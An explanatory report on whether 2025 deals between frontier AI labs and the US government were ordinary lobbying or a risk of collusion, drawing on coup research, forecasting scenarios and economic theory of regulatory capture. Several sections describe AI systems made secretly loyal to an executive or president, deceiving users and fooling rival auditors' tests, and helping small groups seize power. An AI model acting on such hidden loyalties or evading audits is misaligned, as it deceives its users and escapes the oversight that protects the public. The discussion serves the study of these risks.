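# Were the 2025 ties between AI companies and the US government ordinary lobbying or a risk of collusion?

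## What the companies and the government exchanged, and what is disputed

In 2025 the leading American developers of artificial intelligence (AI) became suppliers, advisers and public allies of the federal government under President Donald Trump. The government bought their models, promised faster permits for the data centers that run them and moved against state laws that several of the companies opposed. The companies announced large investments, some offered their services at a discount, and many gave money to Trump's inauguration. Most of this is on the public record, but people disagree about whether the companies are courting the government as big American industries do under every president, or beginning a dependence that could one day let officials and company leaders hold power together outside the law.

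### What each side wanted

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, reason and produce software across many subjects. The Defense Department's AI office, CDAO (2025), used the term for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI when it announced awards to them worth up to $200 million each. Among other technology firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, and Nvidia designs the chips. Much of what critics list as evidence of closeness between AI companies and the government concerns Apple, Amazon or Nvidia, so we can learn little about the labs from it.

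AI labs need several things that only the government can provide. Three days after taking office, Trump issued *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025, Federal Register), which gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The companies responded with lists of requests. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, submitted its list and described how long the company had to wait for government. A transmission line to power a data center can take ten years or more, and the clearance a lab needs for classified work can take a year or longer. Federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice. Lehane also asked for tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. In July, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025, Federal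 Register) offered large projects faster reviews, federal land and financial support.

Export rules matter to the labs too, because they decide which countries may buy American AI chips and so where a lab's customers and rivals can build. Meyer (2025) reported in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries to have uncapped access, Google objected to the existing rule altogether, and Anthropic wanted tighter limits, including a ban on selling China a weaker Nvidia chip that the rules still allowed.

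OpenAI proposed an explicit trade on state law. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states and suggested that companies that voluntarily let the federal government examine their models should get protection from state rules on frontier model security. "You don't have to go through the state stuff," he said of the incentive, in an interview quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). Meyer saw a weakness in the offer, since most of the top labs, including OpenAI, had already agreed to such testing under President Joe Biden. OpenAI also conceded, in a footnote to its submission, that preemption (federal action that overrides state law) would require an act of Congress. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that a proposed moratorium on state AI rules failed in Congress. In December Trump turned to an executive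 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The government does not train frontier models and has chosen to buy them. CDAO described a "commercial-first approach" and wanted the models for combat, intelligence and office work, to keep an advantage over adversaries. Lehane added that the government needs models trained on classified data, which the market will not supply by itself, for jobs such as analyzing satellite imagery.

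The companies also gave Trump political credit. The day after the inauguration, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, stood beside him to announce Stargate, a data-center venture that might reach $500 billion. All three said he had helped make it possible. Boak and Miller (2025), in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment*, pointed out that the project dated from 2024 and that construction had already begun.

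Tech companies and their leaders also made donations and offered the government discounts. *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a report by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, lists inaugural gifts of $1 million each from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta or their leaders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife later gave $25 million to a political committee that backs Trump. Engadget's *Big Tech bent the knee for Trump in 2025* (2025) reports that Microsoft offered federal agencies up to $3.1 billion in services.

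| 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI safety | Boak and Miller |
| January 21 | OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announce Stargate at the White House | Boak and Miller |
| January 23 | Trump orders an AI Action Plan within 180 days | Federal Register |
| March 13 | OpenAI sends the White House its requests for the plan | Lehane |
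| July 14 | The Defense Department announces awards to four labs | CDAO |
| July 23 | Trump orders faster permits for data centers, in the month the Action Plan appears | Federal Register |
| August | Amazon's cloud business offers the government up to $1 billion in credits | Engadget |
| September | Technology executives praise Trump at a White House gathering | Public Citizen |
| September–October | California enacts AI laws, including one known as SB 53 | Arroyo |
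| December 11 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws | White House |

### Five terms

People who argue about these events often use one word for quite different things, so the terms need fixing before the argument starts.

*Ordinary accommodation* means lobbying, donating to, praising and selling to whichever administration holds office, legally and in ways a company can reverse. Microsoft's inauguration donations are an example. Engadget reports that the company gave $500,000 to Trump's first inauguration, the same to Biden's, and $1 million to Trump's second. Its habit of donating explains why it gave again, but not why it doubled the amount.

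*Regulatory capture* happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. An example would be a town taxi board, run by taxi owners, that turns down every application for a new license. The members may break no law and may sincerely believe the town has enough taxis.

*Coercion* is the government's use of contracts, permits or penalties to make a company do what it would otherwise refuse to do. For example, a health inspector coerces a restaurant owner by withholding a certificate until the owner takes down a poster for the mayor's opponent. Real cases are often less clear. Public Citizen recounts that Trump made an angry call to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and that the company then dropped a plan to show shoppers how much Trump's tariffs added to prices. The call was certainly pressure, but Public Citizen mentions no threat to a contract or permit, so whether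 it was coercion depends on what Bezos had reason to fear.

*Mutual dependence* exists when a government and a company would each lose heavily if the other withdrew. For example, a town may depend on its one large factory for taxes, while the factory cannot run without the town's water. Buying and selling alone do not create mutual dependence, because a city hall that can buy its paper from ten stationers does not depend on any of them.

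*Collusion*, the most serious of the five, here means open or tacit cooperation between officials and a company's leaders to gain or keep power outside legal limits. For example, it is collusion if a mayor loses an election and the owner of the firm that counts the ballots agrees to report a different result. It is also collusion if the owner guesses what the mayor wants and does it without the two ever speaking. Lawyers also use the word for competitors who secretly fix prices or divide a market, a separate matter called *antitrust collusion* throughout this report.

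A relationship can therefore be corrupt or very harmful without being collusion. An official who sells a permit for cash commits a crime but remains as answerable to courts and voters as before. Conflicts of interest belong in the same category. Public Citizen cites a New York Times investigation which found that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, kept at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. If that is right, it is a good reason for an ethics inquiry, but it is not evidence of a plan to escape legal limits on power. Collusion can also happen without bribery, since a company could help a president stay in office unlawfully without either side paying the other.

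### Two readings of the same year

Those more alarmed by the 2025 deals worry about what they could lead to. An agency that comes to run its planning or weapons on one company's models would find it hard to drop that company, and the company would find it hard to refuse the president if it had borrowed and built in reliance on federal permits and purchases. Each side would then have a reason to protect the other. If AI systems can do work that once took thousands of willing officials and soldiers, a small group might seize power with few people placed to stop it. This argument holds even if no one colluded in 2025, as long as the dependence would be hard to undo once complete.

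The other reading, that this was ordinary lobbying, starts from how familiar the behavior is. OpenAI complained about slow permits to Biden's Commerce Department before it complained to Trump's White House. Engadget harshly criticizes the companies but attributes their conduct to shareholders, tax and tariff advantages and fear of Trump's anger, all of which would apply under another president with the same powers. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* found that newer AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spent much less on lobbying than Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft or Google, which is itself an AI lab. It also cautions that political committees and gifts to Trump's projects may matter more than lobbying. On this view, rival companies, courts, Congress and elections constrain the relationship.

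Some facts fit both accounts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls that AI companies called themselves "pro-regulation" throughout 2023 and changed their message as power shifted in Washington. The institute takes this as a sign of bad faith, but companies that were accommodating whoever held power would have done the same, and they could change their message again. The two sides also disagree about early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts official use of a supplier's products. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Some readers see evidence that a company could still refuse the government, while others focus on the consequences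 Anthropic faced for refusing. The useful test is whether either side can still walk away and bear the consequences.

### Who is worried, and about what

AI safety researchers worry mainly about the future. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how labs use their most advanced systems internally, describes two ways elected officials could lose power. Governments might come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations without anyone intending a takeover. Or a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a new system might try to take power.

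*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes an explicitly fictional scenario in which officials and lab executives sit on a secret council created out of fear of China. One company wins three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems, and by the 2030s its executives steer most decisions. Because the scenario is invented, it proves nothing about 2025. The profile also lists reasons power might stay dispersed, including strong commercial competition and a larger number of frontier companies.

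Critics of corporate power object to what has already happened. In its introduction to an interview with its co-executive director Sarah West, the AI Now Institute charges that the government and the biggest firms have struck "exclusive procurement and land deals" at the expense of smaller competitors. "Exclusive" is a strong word, since four rival labs received Pentagon awards with the same ceiling in 2025, although four is still a small field. In its report, Public Citizen objects to favoritism, citing weak enforcement against large companies, more contracts, and a White House that sides with industry against the states. It also calls the administration authoritarian and warns about what such a government could do with these companies' support. That warning is close to the safety researchers' fear, but most of the report's evidence concerns favors and money.

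People worried about a coup in the 2030s and people worried about monopoly today use different language but can want the same lawsuits. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a safety organization, used its recommendations for the Action Plan to ask for vigorous antitrust enforcement against a concentration of power in AI.

Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts after the January 6, 2021 riot at the Capitol, and many conservatives still regard the largest technology companies as political adversaries with too much control over speech. These critics also dislike it when Washington overrides Republican-led states on the companies' behalf. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Inside the administration, the critics seemed at first to have an ally in Gail Slater, who took charge of antitrust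 enforcement at the Justice Department. She was a former adviser to Vice President JD Vance with a reputation for being willing to challenge the big platforms, but she left after little more than a year. Public Citizen says she apparently left because lobbyists allied with Trump found her in the way of large mergers.

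## The argument that mutual dependence could lead to collusion

Spelled out in full, the more alarmed reading of the 2025 deals is an argument in five steps.

1. Officials control contracts, permits and rules that a frontier AI company cannot get elsewhere.
2. The companies control the most capable AI models, which the government buys instead of building.
3. Each side comes to depend on the other, until a break would hurt both badly.
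4. Oversight weakens, because the officials who ought to investigate the company are also its customers and patrons. A scandal at the company would embarrass them too.
5. Advanced AI replaces the many people who could have refused an unlawful order or reported it, so a few officials and executives could keep power illegally.

All the steps before the last could happen with any large supplier, and would usually lead to regulatory capture, high prices or both. Only the last step, when the people who could refuse are no longer there, makes this an argument about illegal power and about AI in particular.

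### Why it matters who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. Troops have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policy, and everyone else has to keep working. Any of them can refuse. In 1973, for example, the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss the prosecutor, but the earlier refusals made the dismissal far more politically damaging. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by using advanced AI in place of the supporters it would once have needed.

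Coup plotters do not need to win over a whole army. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten carried out a coup in 1981. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain that soldiers mostly want to avoid shooting one another and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the other soldiers go along and the coup succeeds.

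American soldiers strongly expect one another to stand by the Constitution, so Davidson thinks a president attempting a coup would get little help from them. Replacing soldiers with robots and drones would change that. He thinks a coup might succeed if a tenth of the machines obeyed the plotter and the others did nothing during the crisis.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked why weapons makers have never used their own fighter planes to take over a country. Davidson knew of no such attempt and said that the makers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and that several competing manufacturers would all have to join in. AI could remove both obstacles if machines do the fighting and only one or two labs supply the software.

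### Loyalty and access

Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

*Singular loyalty*, in which AI systems obey one person or a small group, can develop in full view. In one imagined case, a military rushes to buy robots because a foreign rival looks threatening, and the head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow presidential orders. The designers train them to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority. On AXRP, Davidson said the Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he was not confident that its text, written without robot armies in mind, would forbid one that obeyed only the president.

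*Secret loyalty* means that AI systems appear to serve their users while working for someone else. A lab's chief executive is the most likely culprit, and could have AI systems plant the loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on until some version reached the government or the armed forces. When the report appeared, developers could train models to deceive, but the deception was crude and easy to find. Detection also depends on access. In an experiment the report cites, teams with a model's training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model missed it. An official reluctant to upset an important supplier might settle for only questioning the model.

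*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities. This could happen if one lab pulls far ahead of the others, or if a lab's leaders replace their researchers with AI and keep the best models to themselves. By 2026 the leading labs were holding back some of their strongest models, though labs can do this for safety as well as out of ambition. Davidson gave a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. If that happened, a four-month lead would be about as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, its much weaker predecessor.

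Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. A president with exclusive access could ask AI advisers how to get obedient systems into the army, and a chief executive with the best models could plant loyalties too subtle for outside auditors to find.

### How much of the argument the authors make

Davidson and colleagues mostly treat a coup by a head of state and a coup by a company executive as separate dangers, but they connect state and company in several places. The government might centralize AI development in a single national project, an idea a congressional commission has supported, and this could give the project a lead of many years. A leading lab might lobby for restrictions on its rivals, using national security as a plausible excuse, or even sabotage their work, which Davidson and colleagues think is more likely if the government approves. In a footnote, they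 add that senior officials could in effect become executives of an AI project, and could then order staff to make its AI systems secretly loyal to them.

They do not combine these passages into an account of how mutual dependence weakens oversight until officials and executives protect each other. The idea of the overseer as customer and patron comes more from critics of corporate power such as Public Citizen and the AI Now Institute. The five-step argument therefore takes its ending from safety researchers and much of its beginning from critics of the industry.

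Mutual dependence might instead lead a government and a lab to restrain each other. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends contracts that give both sides significant bargaining power, including the power to veto especially dangerous projects, and describes this as a particularly promising safeguard.

Davidson's remarks on AXRP contain a better reason to expect cooperation, although he was comparing two kinds of coup, not describing a joint one. A company has exclusive access to its models by default, but it would have to hide any loyalty it planted in them, perhaps for years, because someone could discover it by running a new test on an old model. It would also have to keep control of hundreds of different military systems that contractors design and inspect. A president can openly demand obedient systems and claim lawful authority to do so, but would have to intervene deeply in a lab to control its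 best models. This comparison suggests that an ambitious person on either side would have a clear reason to cooperate with the other, since the company has the technology and the president has the authority.

### Two invented partnerships

In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a company named Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, with Chinese competitors only months behind. The US government then sets up Project Fortress, a program with a secret council where company and government meet. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another lab, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger fails. After citizens ask their personal AI advisers,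 most of them made by the same two companies, and hear that the merger serves the national interest, the president's proposal quietly fails.

The tax revenue gives the government a reason to protect the companies even if no official is corrupt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-authored *AI-Enabled Coups* and wrote the profile containing this scenario, compared the situation to that of oil states. She estimated that oil provides roughly 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived and perhaps because it depends on oil less. If strong institutions explain it, the United States has some protection, but if lower dependence does, democracy would be in danger in any country whose government relied mainly on AI revenue, whatever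 its history.

The other scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed forecasts of AI development. In 2027, the chief executive of a company called OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He makes the company's future models secretly loyal to him, using an unmonitored AI system that never refuses a request. A few compliant employees give him the access he needs because he tells them he is hunting for spies. The president then creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives and takes away the chief executive's special privileges, but by then the committee's AI is working for the chief executive.

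The committee lobbies for a single national AI project to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to give the rival labs' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and win permission to audit OpenBrain's AI, but it fools their tests. Officials attribute the remaining complaints to envy. A politician close to OpenBrain's chief executive wins the 2028 election and appoints him as an adviser. The adviser gradually becomes the real ruler, while the president keeps the title.

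The officials in both stories are closer to dupes than to accomplices. So are those in a shorter scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which the government appoints a scientist to run a national AI project and he eventually surrounds the White House with robots. The three scenarios illustrate how a joint project set up for respectable reasons could give one partner the means to overpower the other, rather than how the partners could collude.

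### What it costs to walk away

Whether a relationship stays an ordinary exchange or turns into coercion or collusion depends partly on what each side would lose by ending it. In an invented example, a president asks a lab to remove a safeguard so that officials can monitor political opponents. Invented points stand for whatever the two leaders care about, including money, influence and staying out of prison. By agreeing, the lab's leader would lose 5 points, counting lawsuits, lost customers and staff who quit, and the president would gain 4.

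| Illustration | Lab's leader loses if the relationship ends | President loses if the relationship ends | Response to the president's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 2 | 2 | The lab refuses and can afford to leave |
| Coercion | 10 | 2 | The lab gives in |
| Mutual dependence | 10 | 10 | The lab can refuse, because the president cannot afford to drop it |

In the exchange, the lab has other customers, so it would rather lose 2 points by leaving than 5 by agreeing. In the coercive relationship, the lab's future depends on federal permits and contracts, while the president has other suppliers. The president's threat is therefore credible, and the lab gives up 5 points to avoid losing 10. When both would lose 10 points if the relationship ended, the threat is not credible, because the president would lose 10 points over something worth 4. Mutual dependence then protects the lab from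 this demand, much as Davidson and colleagues hope a contract with a veto would.

The danger comes when an outsider threatens the relationship. Suppose a congressional inquiry is about to force the president and the lab apart, and they could stop it by illegally using the lab's systems to spy on and blackmail members of Congress. Each leader would lose 5 points in expected punishment. If a separation would lose them 10 points each, colluding would leave both 5 points better off, so they have a reason to do it. They would have no such reason if each stood to lose only 2 points from separating. In the coercive relationship, colluding would leave the lab's leader 5 points better off and the president 3 points worse off, so the lab would have to compensate the president, perhaps with a bribe.

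AI could lower the expected punishment. If the plan needed hundreds of analysts and agents, any of whom might talk, the expected punishment could easily be 20 points for each leader, and even two leaders who badly needed each other would leave Congress alone. If AI did the work, the expected punishment might fall to 5 points.

Competition between labs could remove most of the president's reason to collude, because a second good supplier might reduce the president's losses from 10 points to 2. But it also makes a lab that depends on the government easier to coerce, because a rival can replace it if it refuses. Davidson made a similar point on the AXRP podcast, saying that a few competing companies could be in a weak position if the president demanded models without safeguards. This calculation doesn't account for conscience, and some people would refuse whatever their incentives.

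### How likely the authors think it is

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI itself does not take over first. They think the chance is higher if small groups are included. These estimates are not for the specific OpenBrain story, which Kastner's note describes as one of a few plausible versions that seem about equally likely.

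The story also depends on several assumptions. Developers must be able to give AI systems the goals they intend, while nobody else can reliably check those goals, and Kastner concedes some tension between the two. One company must have a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. A reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the LessWrong forum doubted that subtle manipulation by a secretly loyal AI could raise the odds of success more than tenfold. If the odds started very low, a tenfold increase would still leave success unlikely, though the reader held this view with low confidence.

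On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up." He thought two of the necessary steps were each less likely than not, perhaps 40%. Multiplying those gives 16%, which he treated as roughly consistent with his answer. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or the president could carry out a coup.

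The two estimates cover different events under different conditions, so averaging them would be a mistake. Neither gives a separate probability for officials and executives acting together. Both are informed guesses, and there are no past AI-enabled coups to check them against.

### Where the argument is weakest

The argument depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would worry about moderate concentrations of power, like those seen in history, but not very much about extreme ones. AI has improved quickly since 2025, but singular and secret loyalties become dangerous on this scale only when governments and armed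 forces hand important work to the systems that have them.

Hadshar's interviewer pointed out that armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar found this more worrying than reassuring, because an institution that has long avoided AI will have little practice in checking it when a crisis forces it to adopt AI quickly. Davidson and colleagues add that rules against misuse must exist before the dangerous capabilities do, so waiting for proof would mean acting too late. These are good reasons to write careful procurement rules now, but they do not show that the companies and the government are already moving toward a coup.

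The argument also assumes that officials and executives would want the same thing, but people who seek power tend to be poor at sharing it. AI makes this problem worse because, as Davidson and colleagues warn, a successful coup leader could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems. An executive who helped a president escape legal limits could then become unnecessary, and a president who relied on a lab's models could never be sure whom they obeyed. The AI Futures Project observes that many of today's prominent authoritarian regimes look more like one-person takeovers than small-group conspiracies. It also notes that a chief executive would have to be extraordinarily confident that an AI built to be secretly loyal to him was not just pretending. The need for such confidence might deter a cautious executive.

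In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar answers that people often fail to act on their long-term interests. Elites might be distracted by unemployment or a possible war, might not learn about private deals, or might accept enormous wealth in return for political power they never expect to use. This explains how people could go along with a takeover they would later regret. It is less convincing about the two principal partners, who would presumably be watching each other closely.

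Having several competing labs makes every version of the plot harder to carry out. Davidson argued on AXRP that even two labs with separately trained models would bring much of the benefit. Each could inspect the other's systems for secret loyalties, and a military could let one company's AI control a robot while another's had the power to shut it down. A plotter would then need to corrupt both. The number of developers has also grown: Davidson and colleagues count four groups that made the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since.

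They still expect the number of frontier labs to shrink, because training costs are rising and an early lead in automated research could become permanent. Some dangers would remain even with many competitors. Rival manufacturers of military equipment might all design their products with the same lab's AI, so the products would share its hidden flaws. Hadshar pointed out that a president could buy systems from many competing suppliers and require all of them to obey the president personally. The labs would have to refuse together, which competitors are not used to doing. She also thought that executives from several companies, or executives and officials, could end up holding power as a group.

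80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight, the obvious remedy for a lab that plants secret loyalties, could also make it easier for officials to seize power. Davidson nevertheless told AXRP that constraints on both labs and presidents were so weak in 2025 that even a single national project could reduce the risk of a coup if it were carefully designed to do so. He would prefer several regulated labs to either a national project or the weak constraints of 2025.

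Hadshar doubted that people could easily tell normal corruption and collusion among business elites from the beginning of a permanent loss of power. Her doubt is a reason for vigilance, but if the early stages of a takeover would look like ordinary favors, any such favors in 2025 are weak evidence that one has begun.

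## The argument that companies accommodate every administration

If the first steps toward a takeover could look like ordinary favors, it helps to know why companies seek ordinary favors from government. Economists have studied that question for more than fifty years, mostly in industries such as oil, trucking and airlines, and their explanation doesn't depend on a conspiracy.

### What an industry buys from a government

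In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that the state is a possible resource or threat to every industry, because it can give or take money and can forbid or compel action. He thought that industries usually acquired regulation and shaped it for their own benefit, whereas many economists at the time assumed that it existed to protect the public.

An industry might want cash from the government, barriers against newcomers, legal price-fixing or rules that restrict a substitute. Railroads, for example, disliked competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash, which they would have had to split with every new refinery. Stigler estimated that the quotas cost American consumers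 $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

Economists use the word *rent* for income that a firm gains through politics instead of open competition, and *rent-seeking* for the pursuit of it. In return for rents, an industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money. Most voters never object, because each loses too little for the arrangement to be worth learning about.

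Stigler's article is now the usual starting point for the idea of regulatory capture, though it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed what economists had added since, including the effects of people moving between jobs in agencies and industry, of information that only the company has, and of outright pressure. In some of the models he discussed, a legislature relies on an agency to find out about a company, and the company rewards the agency for keeping quiet about what it finds. The same could happen between an AI lab and the officials who test its models.

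Good evidence that this happens often is harder to find. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if the public would be better off without the rule, and weak if the rule still does more good than harm. Suppose a rule brings benefits worth 10 and costs 4. If industry influence wastes 3, the public still gains 3, and the capture is weak. If it wastes 8, the public loses 2, and the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They also warn against inferring capture from who benefits. In 1927 federal officials refused to widen the range of frequencies open to radio stations, and later writers blamed the existing broadcasters. Moss and a co-author found essentially no evidence of improper influence, and listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too. Similarly, a policy that pleases AI labs might have causes other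 than their influence.

### Paying to be left alone

Companies also give money to avoid harm. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform*, calls this rent extraction and illustrates it with beer. If Congress considers a $1 tax on each six-pack, brewers will pay politicians up to the profit they would lose to have the tax dropped. The money then goes to campaign funds instead of the Treasury. Unlike rent-seeking, which benefits both sides, rent extraction benefits the politician and only spares the company a loss, so the company need not like the politician or share any of his aims.

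A president with wide discretion over tariffs, permits, lawsuits and contracts can make many threats of this kind, some of them unspoken. In September 2025, The Hill's *CEOs, tech leaders jump at chance to shmooze with Trump* reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, expected tariffs to cost the company $1.1 billion in the next quarter. Cook gave $1 million to the inauguration. A gift of that size would pay for itself if it raised the chance of avoiding one quarter of such costs by 1 in 1,100. This calculation holds whether the donor admires the president or despises him, but it leaves out damage to the donor's reputation. Apple is not a frontier lab, but federal decisions about chips and power lines also involve stakes far larger than a donation. Economists have tried to measure what political connections are worth, though a company can sensibly buy them without knowing their value.

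Executives can also have more personal reasons to fear an administration. NPR's *Tech moguls Altman, Bezos and Zuckerberg donate to Trump's inauguration fund* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dined with Trump months after Trump threatened to put him in prison. The article also calls it "not unusual" for Silicon Valley to support an incoming administration.

Lobbyists describe the exchange in much the same way. Chris Carney, a former Democratic congressman who advises clients at a law firm, told The Hill that business leaders are "far more transactional than ideological" and that those who are not at the table "may be on the menu." A senior lobbyist who spoke anonymously said, "You have to kiss the ring, you have to show up." The lobbyist tells clients never to call a Trump policy wrong, but to support its aim and suggest a slightly different approach.

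Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, argued on Politico's podcast *Public praise and shared foes* that companies' flattery might be especially strategic with Trump. The podcast's description calls flattering a president-elect "typical." Kovacevich is not neutral, since Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) lists OpenAI and Apple among his group's partners. A consultant who served in the first Trump White House went further in Bloomberg Government's *Trump White House Lobbying Requires Shared Mission, Battle Scars*, arguing that too many companies still prefer courting legislators and career staff to hiring lobbyists with political ties to the administration. The title's phrase "shared mission" suggests a closer bond than Carney's.

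White House spokesman Kush Desai said in June 2026 that Trump wanted to work with "every American business and business leader," according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Leveraged His Young Daughter to Win Over Trump*. In January 2025, Trump denied that the technology executives would get anything from him, Public Citizen notes.

These people were all explaining why executives flatter presidents, not answering the argument about AI-enabled coups. They only imply that the flattery hides no larger danger.

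### Why the loyalty should be shallow

If executives support whoever can hurt or help them, they should stop supporting a person who loses that power. Quartz (2025) reports that chief executives quit Trump's business councils in 2017 over his remarks about a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, issued statements about democracy after the Capitol riot in 2021, and flattered him in 2025. At the start of his second term, Trump said the executives had all been with Biden and "Now they're all with me."

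In Axios' *Tech employees go silent as CEOs donate to Trump's inaugural fund* (2024), Paul Argenti, who teaches corporate communication at Dartmouth, said that donating to the inauguration was good government relations but shortsighted. Argenti doubted that Zuckerberg or Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, could be completely loyal to Trump, who he said believes in loyalty. Trump may not respect the two men much either. A 2026 book by the reporters Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan claims that he privately mocked them and showed Elon Musk their texts, according to The Next Web's *Trump mocked Zuckerberg and Bezos for 'first-class groveling', new book claims*. The White House has not confirmed the story.

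Companies also hedge by courting lawmakers from both parties, as Bloomberg Government found AI firms doing in 2025 while they celebrated their access to Trump. An official who promises a favor may be out of office in two years, and a company that has offended the other party will then need new allies. AI companies also want different things, so an administration that satisfies one will sometimes anger another. In December 2025, Nvidia won approval to sell AI chips to China, the sort of sale that Anthropic had wanted the government to restrict.

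Some of the companies do share aims with Trump, however. Tech Policy Press' *Tech's Love Affair With Trump Grows Stronger by the Day* describes companies that want him to use American influence against European regulation, and Zuckerberg publicly promised to work with him against foreign governments that pressed for more censorship. Reason's *The Tech Bros Love Trump Because the Democrats Pushed Them Away* argues that leading progressives oppose the economic power of successful technology firms on principle, which would give them a lasting reason to prefer Republicans. The companies' support for him may therefore last longer than a particular tariff, although wanting lighter regulation is very different from wanting a president to stay in power illegally.

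### How competitors, courts, Congress and elections should prevent collusion

**Competitors.** Davidson thought that rival labs could inspect one another's systems for secret loyalties. They would also have a commercial reason to do so, because exposing a lab that had rigged its models for a president could win them its customers and contracts. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a related argument in August 2025, when he called the state of the industry "Goldilocks." He wrote in a post that five major American companies were competing hard, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the full text, which adds that the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. Sacks thought this could not happen if one model were improving itself to the point where no other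 could catch up, though he allowed that the situation might change.

Sacks later ruled out a federal bailout for the industry on the same grounds. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* contrasts this with journalist Shakeel Hashim's view that bailouts could follow naturally if officials treat the race with China as a matter of survival. Competition did grow. In July 2026 a model called Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, strengthened Sacks's case against regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* also calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety, a principle that suits a company with strong rivals. But even with five capable suppliers, we would not know how many would refuse an unlawful request.

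Federal judges serve for life and need nothing from a president or a lab. They can force both to produce documents and can strike down unlawful orders. Two days before Google's chief executive dined with Trump in September 2025, a judge let the company keep its Chrome browser but barred some exclusive agreements and ordered it to share data with competitors. The Justice Department had argued for tougher limits, so Google's friendliness with the president had not ended the government's case. Citing the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill, Moss and Carpenter note that courts can review a decision only after it is made, and only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. If a deal is secret, nobody may know enough to sue.

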